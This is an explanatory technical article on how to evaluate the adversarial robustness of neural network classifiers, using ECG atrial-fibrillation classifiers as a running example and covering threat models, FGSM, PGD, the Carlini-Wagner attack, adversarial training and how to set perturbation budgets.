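# How to evaluate the adversarial robustness of neural network classifiers, with medical signals as the demanding case

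## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust to adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier mislabels it although its true label has not changed. A classifier is robust to the extent that no such alteration exists. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these and other attacks on learned models, along with defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as a property of a model under a defined threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about the attacker. It distinguishes robustness from safety, which is a property of the whole system around the model. A fragile model can be part of a fairly safe system if, for example, a cardiologist reads every recording before anyone acts on it.

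### The classifier, its scores and its gradient

One example is a classifier of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A single-lead ECG, the kind a smart watch or hand-held device produces, is one voltage trace. For a public competition in 2017, the research archive PhysioNet released 8,528 such traces, sampled 300 times a second, so a thirty-second recording is a list of 9,000 numbers. *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the task as telling atrial fibrillation (AF), which is uncoordinated activity of the heart's upper chambers, from normal rhythm, other rhythms and noise. AF affects 1–2% of the general population and is associated with a significant risk of stroke, according to *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration*.

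A neural network classifier is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. It takes the 9,000 voltages and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose the logits for a normal recording are 4 for Normal, 1 for AF, 2 for Other and −1 for Noise. To convert them to probabilities, we raise *e* to the power of each logit and divide by the total, which gives Normal 84% and AF 4%. The classifier chooses the class with the highest logit as its label. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, here 4 − 2 = 2, and the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative.

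The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is about 0.18 here, and would be about 3.2 if the true label were AF. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over many labelled recordings.

An attacker changes the input and leaves the parameters fixed. If $x$ is the recording, $y$ its true label and $z(x)$ the logits, then the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(z(x), y)$, is a list of 9,000 numbers, one for each voltage sample. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that voltage increases. The standard gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), nudge each voltage up or down based on these numbers.

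Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer network trained on the PhysioNet recordings. The network had an average accuracy of 0.88 on the three rhythm classes. In the two examples they show, it correctly classified a normal trace with 99% confidence and an AF trace with 100%. After a slight, smooth change to each, it classified the normal trace as AF and the AF trace as normal, both with 100% confidence.

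### The definition and its weak point

Formally, let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives, $D$ a measure of distance between two inputs, and $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

The distance is most often the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single voltage sample) or the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original $x$ correctly, so two published success rates may have different denominators.

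The evaluator assumes that the true label has stayed the same because the budget is small, but the formula does not check this. Han and colleagues tested the assumption by showing 250 pairs of original and altered traces to two clinicians, who on average put both traces in the same class for 246.5 of the pairs. With ECGs, the original label may also be in doubt. Clifford and colleagues report a high level of disagreement among the experts on a significant fraction of the recordings. Han and colleagues count 279 noise recordings in the set of 8,528, while *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network* reports 46. If cardiologists would also disagree about a trace, it is hard to call a change in the classifier's answer a failure of robustness.

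Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the idea of adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the wording of spam could get it past linear filters. Two papers from 2013 then set the pattern for most later work by running an optimisation procedure on the model itself to find the alteration. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017, added keywords to malicious PDF files; five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a file past a linear detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly perceptible changes that made image classifiers err, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Work on the phenomenon continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial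 Perturbations* (2026).

### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the standard guide to testing robustness, argues that a claim of robustness needs a threat model even when nobody fears an attack, because without one the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could refute it by replacing the recording.

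An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a wrong label chosen in advance. Han and colleagues used both. They pushed AF recordings towards Normal, because a missed AF diagnosis may lead to stroke or heart failure, and pushed the other three classes towards any wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so restricting the test to a single target can make a classifier look more robust, but never less. "Targeted" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Biggio and Roli call an attack targeted when it is aimed at particular samples or users, whatever wrong label results. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, use the term for the choice of wrong label, as does most work on neural networks.

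An attacker's capabilities are the changes they can make, limited by the budget and any further constraints that the domain imposes. For ECGs, *ECGadv* (2019) describes one attacker who can alter stored recordings, perhaps for medical fraud, and another who intercepts data on its way to a cloud service. It argues that a subtle perturbation leaves the features that identify the patient nearly intact, while swapping in another patient's trace, which might be easier, would replace them. This difference matters only where someone checks which patient the trace came from.

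An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, in which the attacker knows the whole model and its defences, to black-box access, in which the attacker can only query the model or knows nothing about its internals. Serban and colleagues count preprocessing of the raw input as part of the system, so white-box access to an ECG classifier includes knowledge of any filtering and rescaling before the network. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something. For example, someone attacking an ECG classifier knows that it was trained on ECGs.

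Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a cryptography rule from 1883. It allows a small secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed filter in every device sold does not, because a leak would compromise all the devices at once. There is also evidence that secrecy adds little protection. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker only the PDF detector's labels on 100 sample files. This was enough to train a substitute model, and attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker with the same goals and capabilities,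 but not vice versa.

A precise threat model may still be irrelevant. Serban and colleagues stress that it describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble any real attacker.

### Two ways to measure robustness

One common measure fixes the budget and looks for the worst result within it. Carlini and colleagues write it as the expected worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(z(x'),y)\Big],$$

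where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs and their labels. If one counts errors in place of the loss, the same idea gives robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Leaving the input alone is a permitted change too, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of correct labels on unaltered inputs.

The other measure fixes the outcome, an error, and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

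$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\Big].$$

For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x')=t$, with $t$ the chosen label. Some papers report the median in place of the average.

Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs whose smallest harmful change is larger than $\varepsilon$. The average smallest harmful change doesn't determine this share. Suppose the smallest harmful change for one ECG classifier is 10 microvolts on every recording, while for another it is 2 microvolts on half the recordings and 18 on the rest. Both average 10 microvolts, but at a budget of 5 microvolts their robust accuracies are 100% and 50%.

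Either measure can mislead if it is reported without clean accuracy. Among the handwritten-digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested, a linear model needed the largest average change, 0.14 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. But it had been constrained so heavily in training that it got 20% of unaltered test images wrong. A network with 1.54% test error needed an average change of only 0.065.

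### Why a failed attack proves so little

Evaluators usually can't compute the maximum or the minimum in these formulas. Even if each of 9,000 voltages could only go up or down by $\varepsilon$, one recording would have $2^{9000}$ altered versions. Evaluators therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches the permitted region and returns the worst input it finds.

An adversarial example found by an attack proves that the classifier has that weakness. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. The worst input found is at most as bad as the worst input that exists, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value. The smallest harmful change found by attack is likewise an upper bound on the true smallest change. Any error in these bounds therefore makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

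Han and colleagues' attack changed the diagnosis on 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. The network's clean accuracy was about 0.88, so its robust accuracy at the budget they used is at most about 0.88 × 0.26, or 0.23. The true figure may be well below that, especially because their attack on AF recordings aimed only for the label Normal, and another wrong label may be easier to reach.

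Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing. The average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and a larger test set makes it more precise. The loss under a particular attack underestimates the worst-case loss, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. When they re-tested published defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks, two that had kept 75% accuracy under the original evaluations fell to below 10% and to 0%. A third, adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, started at 47% and lost little.

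In the 2013 experiments on PDF files, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to flat regions of the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero and the search for an evasive file stops after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

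Biggio and Roli describe white-box attacks as giving "empirical upper bounds" on the damage to a system. These bounds apply only to less informed attackers using the same methods, since a better white-box attack could do more damage. Only an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof bounds the damage from every permitted change.

### Why random testing is no substitute

Adding random noise to each recording many times and counting the errors is a poor test of adversarial robustness, as Carlini and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose that a system errs on one random disturbance in a billion. The chance that a million random trials expose the fault is $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}$, just under 0.1%, and a 95% chance would take about three billion trials. After a million clean trials, such a system is practically indistinguishable from one that never fails, yet a search directed toward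 the fault may find it in a few steps.

Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on their digit classifiers. In the network with 1.54% test error, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. Changes computed to cause errors, averaging 0.065, made the same network misclassify every training image.

A simplified calculation for the ECG shows why an attacker's changes do more damage than random changes of the same size. Suppose that raising any voltage sample by one microvolt shifts the margin by 0.0001, up for some samples and down for others. An attacker who knows the direction for each sample can change all 9,000 by 5 microvolts so that every change lowers the margin. The total reduction is 4.5, more than enough to overturn the margin of 2 in the earlier example. If the signs of the changes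 are random, their effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.05. Real networks are not linear, but small random changes cancel in much the same way, and the gap widens as recordings get longer.

### Three reasons for testing

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three common motives, and each leads to a different test.

If an evaluator expects a real attacker, the threat model should fit that attacker's goals and constraints. For ECG classifiers, Han and colleagues mention attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators, bias introduced into clinical trials, and altered insurance claims. A fraudster who wants an insurance payout for a disease they don't have needs a targeted change from Normal to AF, may be able to submit only a few recordings, and must avoid raising the suspicion of anyone who looks at the trace. The evaluator may reasonably limit the attacker's access to match, but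 should not assume that the attacker is ignorant of the defence.

A manufacturer that expects no attacks may still want to know how badly its classifier can fail under unforeseen disturbances. The attack is then only a way to search for failures, so it makes sense to give it white-box access. The set of permitted changes needs care and should cover what can happen to the signal between the skin and the classifier, such as interference, a loose electrode or a drifting baseline. A small ℓ∞ budget excludes most baseline drift, which can be large without affecting a cardiologist's reading.

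The third motive is scientific comparison of models with one another, or with people, who are far less sensitive to such changes. The comparison needs the same data, budget and strength of attack for every model, and realism matters less. Carlini and colleagues defend simple norm limits on these grounds. They concede that such limits do not match real threats well, but the limits are precise enough for others to check a claim, and a model that fails within them will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

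The motive for the evaluation determines which changes count and how much access the attacker gets. In all three cases, the search for adversarial examples needs to be strong, because the evaluator wants to know the worst that can happen within those limits. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to assume an attacker who will spend as much time as the attack requires.

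## How do the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent work?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and takes a single step of the largest permitted size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. PGD finds many adversarial examples that FGSM misses, though the number depends on its settings.

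### One step along the sign of the gradient

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the recording $x$, with one entry $g_i$ for each sample. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest when every term is largest, so the attacker raises each sample by $\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is negative:

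$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived this step and named it the fast gradient sign method. It takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A targeted version steps in the opposite direction, to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label.

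An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the perturbation across all samples, so the best step changes samples more where the gradient is larger. This step is $\varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

For a linear classifier the approximation is exact. For example, ten seconds of ECG at 300 samples a second gives 3,000 samples, measured here in millivolts. If the classifier's score is the sum of these samples with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, FGSM with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 changes the score by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1.5. With random signs instead of the gradient's signs, the change has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.05 × √3,000, or about 0.027. FGSM's change is about 55 times as large as this standard deviation, and the ratio grows with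 the square root of the number of samples.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear classifier, where the method is exact. The classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. At the same $\varepsilon$, a neural network, for which FGSM is only an approximation, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits.

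They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that they behave this way. It examined networks that are linear within each of many small regions, and found that an input and its FGSM version usually lie in different regions. The path between them is also less linear than a path in a random direction. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) tracked the target class's logit from original images to adversarial ones and found it close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. Still, a gradient measured at the original recording becomes a poorer guide as the attack moves away from it.

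### Many small steps

PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original recording.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a step of size $\alpha$. For ℓ∞, add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$; for ℓ2, add $\alpha g/\lVert g\rVert_2$.
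3. Project back into the permitted region. For ℓ∞, any sample that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. For ℓ2, if the total change has length greater than $\varepsilon$, shrink all of it by the same factor until its length is $\varepsilon$. In both cases, keep the values within the range that the device can record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, checking the label as the attack proceeds.
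5. Restart from new random points. The recording counts as robust only if every run fails.

A toy example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that an input has only two values, that the attacker can change them by $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and that the margin is

$$m = 0.5 - a - b + 2ab.$$

The classifier has two classes, so the cross-entropy loss rises whenever the margin $m$ falls. The attacker therefore moves each value in the direction that lowers $m$. The derivative of $m$ is $-1+2b$ with respect to $a$ and $-1+2a$ with respect to $b$. PGD uses a step of 0.25.

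| Attack | Path of (a, b) | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 0.5: fails |
| PGD from the original input | (0, 0) → (0.25, 0.25) → (0.5, 0.5) | 0: stalls |
| PGD from a nearby start | (0.1, −0.1) → (0.35, 0.15) → (0.6, 0.4) | −0.02: succeeds |

At the original input both slopes are −1, so the linear approximation predicts a margin of −1.5 at (1, 1). The term $2ab$ adds 2, so FGSM ends with the margin it started with. PGD from the original input follows the same diagonal but stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the two classes tie and both slopes are zero. The small offset in the third run breaks the symmetry. If that run continues, it reaches (1, −1) after six more steps, where the margin is −1.5, the lowest in the permitted region. On the way, one step would take $a$ to 1.1, and the projection returns it to 1.

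### Starts, step size and number of steps

Random starts usually matter less than the example may suggest. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

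*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons PGD can still fail badly.

In the toy example, PGD from (0.2, 0.1) with a step size of 0.25 moves to (0.45, 0.35), then to (0.7, 0.6), and then alternates between those two points forever. The margin is positive at both, so the attack fails no matter how many steps it takes. With a step size of 0.125, it succeeds on the third step.

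If the steps are too small, the attack can run out of steps before it crosses the permitted range. A sample that starts at one edge of the range lies $2\varepsilon$ from the other edge, so the number of steps times $\alpha$ should be at least $2\varepsilon$. Common settings easily meet this condition. For images with pixel values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and 20 steps of size 2, which allows a total movement of 40 when 16 is enough.

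Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the total number of steps. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 image classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness, but the average gain was modest. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best. Switching that version from cross-entropy to a margin-based loss lowered the figure to 50.42%, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

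### Which loss to attack

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ and $y$ is the true class. When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term shrinks. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs, so a small gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero.

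Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 changes neither its labels nor its robustness, but it can make PGD fail. If the ECG classifier's logits of 4 for Normal, 1 for AF, 2 for Other and −1 for Noise are scaled this way, the probability of Other drops to about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The whole computed gradient is then zero, and PGD stays where it started. Croce and Hein found a published image classifier with this problem, and PGD was ineffective against it until they divided its logits by a constant. Gradients can also be misleading for reasons other than rounding.

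The margin loss doesn't use probabilities. It is the margin with its sign reversed, so an attack that raises it pushes the classifier towards an error. Its gradient still scales with the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the ECG example, the DLR is −2/3 both before and after multiplying the logits by 100. The DLR needs a third class, so an evaluator cannot use it on a detector that only separates AF from normal rhythm, but can use the plain margin loss instead.

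In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared losses by running Auto-PGD on the same adversarially trained networks. On one classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, robust accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR. A targeted version of DLR, which attacks several wrong labels in turn, lowered it to 67.29% but took about seven times as long. On a harder dataset with 200 categories, the corresponding figures were 37.43%, 32.52% and 31.28%. Starting with cross-entropy and switching to DLR came within 0.4 points of the targeted attack on both networks, with the same amount of computation as an ordinary run. For ℓ2 budgets, the differences were under one point.

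Cross-entropy is sometimes a more effective loss for the attack than the margin loss. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps with the margin loss reduced it to 46.8%. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and count a recording as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under each. Targeted attacks also take little compute for the four-class ECG classifier, since each recording has only three wrong labels to target.

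### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for an error within it. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the size of the change. With $\kappa$ = 0, the second term is positive until class $t$ has the highest logit, then zero, so only the size is left to reduce. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the logit of class $t$ exceeds every other logit by at least $\kappa$.

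The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too low, the attack barely changes the image and never reaches the wrong label, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest value that worked, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 gradient steps each. Attacking one image with one target label can take up to 200,000 steps this way, compared with 20 for a short PGD run, though 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the best result.

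They kept pixels within their valid range by writing each altered pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising $w$. The same substitution works for voltages after rescaling to the device's range. They also started from several random points, because gradient descent can end at a local minimum instead of finding the smallest change.

In the toy example, the smallest successful change raises one value to just over 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged. Its ℓ2 length is about 0.5, while the change that PGD found first, (0.6, 0.4), has length 0.72.

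Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term on handwritten digits. With randomly chosen target labels and the tanh substitution, four versions succeeded on every image. Among these, cross-entropy needed the largest changes, 4.35 on average, and the difference of logits needed the smallest, 3.47. They traced cross-entropy's larger changes to its gradient, which was tiny near the original image and far larger near the adversarial one. Any $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore much too large later on.

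The attack finds changes so small that rounding can undo them. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to whole pixel values before counting successes, and an ECG evaluator should round to the voltage steps that the file format can store. For an untargeted result, the evaluator runs the attack with each wrong label as the target and keeps the smallest change. The resulting distances give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ℓ2 budget.

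Many later papers use "CW" or "C&W" to mean PGD with the margin loss and a fixed perturbation budget, rather than the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Robust accuracy reported under that name comes from an attack that takes much less computation than the original.

### Adversarial training

If an attack can find the inputs on which a network fails, a developer can train on them. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

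$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $S$ for the permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. For each batch of training recordings, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered recordings. The attack has to run afresh for every batch because the parameters keep changing.

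If PGD found the inner maximum exactly, a low value would guarantee robustness on the training data. PGD only approximates the maximum, so adversarial training gives no such guarantee, and the trained network needs testing like any other.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples. This cut the error rate of their digit classifier under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks became robust to FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. Training with PGD worked better, though it lowered accuracy on clean images. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. On unaltered images it had 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Small networks trained with PGD sometimes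 gave every input the same label, which is a risk for classifiers that must fit on a wearable device.

PGD training is slow, so developers still look for ways to train with a single step. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, trained a CIFAR-10 network in 22 minutes, compared with 103 minutes for 10-step PGD training. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks while accuracy under single-step attacks stays high. A small change in settings can trigger it. With a standard training step of 10/255 of the pixel range, their network kept 48.53% accuracy under 10-step PGD. With 12/255, it kept 0.01%. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, so measuring clean accuracy would not have revealed the failure, and a test with FGSM might not have either.

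### How much the attack changes the result

Zhao and colleagues also tested several training methods against five attacks, all at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. The figures below are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet18 network still classified correctly. PGD-10 and PGD-50 take 10 and 50 steps. The margin-loss column shows results for the attack they label "C&W", and AutoAttack is a fixed combination of four attacks.

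| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | PGD-20, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 80.22 | 52.23 | 49.12 | 48.55 | 47.81 | 45.61 |
| FGSM-RS | 82.33 | 51.52 | 45.96 | 45.22 | 44.89 | 42.60 |
| N-FGSM | 80.27 | 51.31 | 47.13 | 46.50 | 45.83 | 43.33 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 81.78 | 51.65 | 48.53 | 47.91 | 47.09 | 44.65 |

FGSM-RS adds random noise to the input before its single gradient step, then clips the combined perturbation to the budget. N-FGSM uses more noise and does not clip the result.

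FGSM overstates robust accuracy by 6.6 to 8.9 points relative to AutoAttack, which itself gives only an upper bound. Increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowers accuracy by less than one point in every row. Switching to the margin loss lowers it further, even with fewer than half as many steps, and AutoAttack lowers it by at least another 2.2 points. The ranking also depends on the attack. FGSM-RS looks slightly more robust than N-FGSM under FGSM, but less robust under every stronger attack.

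### Checking that the attack has converged

An attack has converged when more computation no longer lowers robust accuracy. To check this, an evaluator raises the number of steps and the number of restarts separately and records robust accuracy each time.

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of PGD steps and starts against a CIFAR-10 network trained with the paper's own variant of adversarial training. With one start, robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. With 40 steps, increasing the number of starts from one to 5, 10 and 20 lowered robust accuracy to 51.94%, 51.86% and 51.82%. These drops are so small that more PGD of this kind would lower the accuracy very little.

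By contrast, the accuracy of the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues kept falling as the attack used more steps and more runs. Accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. The error rate thus rose from 6.8% to 10.7%, with no sign of levelling off. The basic attack took steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the permitted range was 0.6 wide. This may partly explain why more steps helped.

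Restarts matter most for inputs where few starting points lead to an error. If one starting point in ten leads to an error on a given recording, a single run finds an error 10% of the time, and 20 runs find at least one 88% of the time.

A flat curve shows only that one attack, with one loss and one step rule, has stopped improving. Mahdi and colleagues took their flat curve as evidence that their network's gradients were not misleading the attack. But in their main comparison, the network trained with the same method kept 52.97% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, 50.89% under PGD with the margin loss, and 49.79% under AutoAttack. The evaluator should therefore repeat the check with smaller steps and with a different loss, and report the lowest result.

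It also helps to record what happens during a run. If the loss is still climbing at the last step, the attack needs more steps; if it jumps up and down, the steps are probably too large. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule asked whether such records can also distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, in three ways: normally, with PGD at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, and with PGD at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2. Durgule then measured robust accuracy using 20-step PGD with three restarts.

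| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then followed single PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, recording at each step the loss, the similarity in direction between successive gradients, and whether the image was misclassified. The average loss levelled off before the 20th step. It ended at similar values for the two adversarially trained networks, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness, and that the step at which the predicted label first changes separates the networks more clearly.

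The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the loss curves come from attacks at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so we would expect similar curves. We would also expect similar timing of failures, since the accuracies in the table suggest that about 85% of correctly classified images on one network and 89% on the other should survive at that budget. The result for gradient direction is more convincing. Early in the attack, the average similarity between successive gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The two networks had almost the same robust accuracy at the attack's budget, so steady gradients are not evidence of robustness, at least for this small network and dataset.

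## How large a change to the input should the attacker be allowed?

The perturbation budget should include the changes that the threat model permits and exclude those that alter the true label. A test with too small a budget misses errors that the attacker could cause, while one with too large a budget counts the classifier as wrong when it correctly assigns a changed input to its new class. For medical signals, evaluators should set the budget in physical units, such as microvolts, and measure accuracy at many budgets.

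### When the budget is too large

The upper limit for an input $x$ with label $y$ is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

where $O$ is the label that people would give and $\bot$ marks inputs that they cannot label. At budgets above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier that never changes its answer looks robust but is wrong on some of the permitted inputs.

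They demonstrated this on handwritten digits, for which the usual ℓ∞ budget is $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Without using the classifier, their attack found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the budget. The attack counted as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. It succeeded on 21% of images at $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 and 37% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.4. When people altered the images by hand, the success rates were 26% and 88%.

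One of the tested networks came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 would alter its correct answer. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but the 0.4 limit allowed changes that turned one digit into another.

No norm avoids this problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer than inputs of another class is as hard as the classification task itself. The best an evaluator can do is choose a budget below $\varepsilon^*$ for nearly all test inputs.

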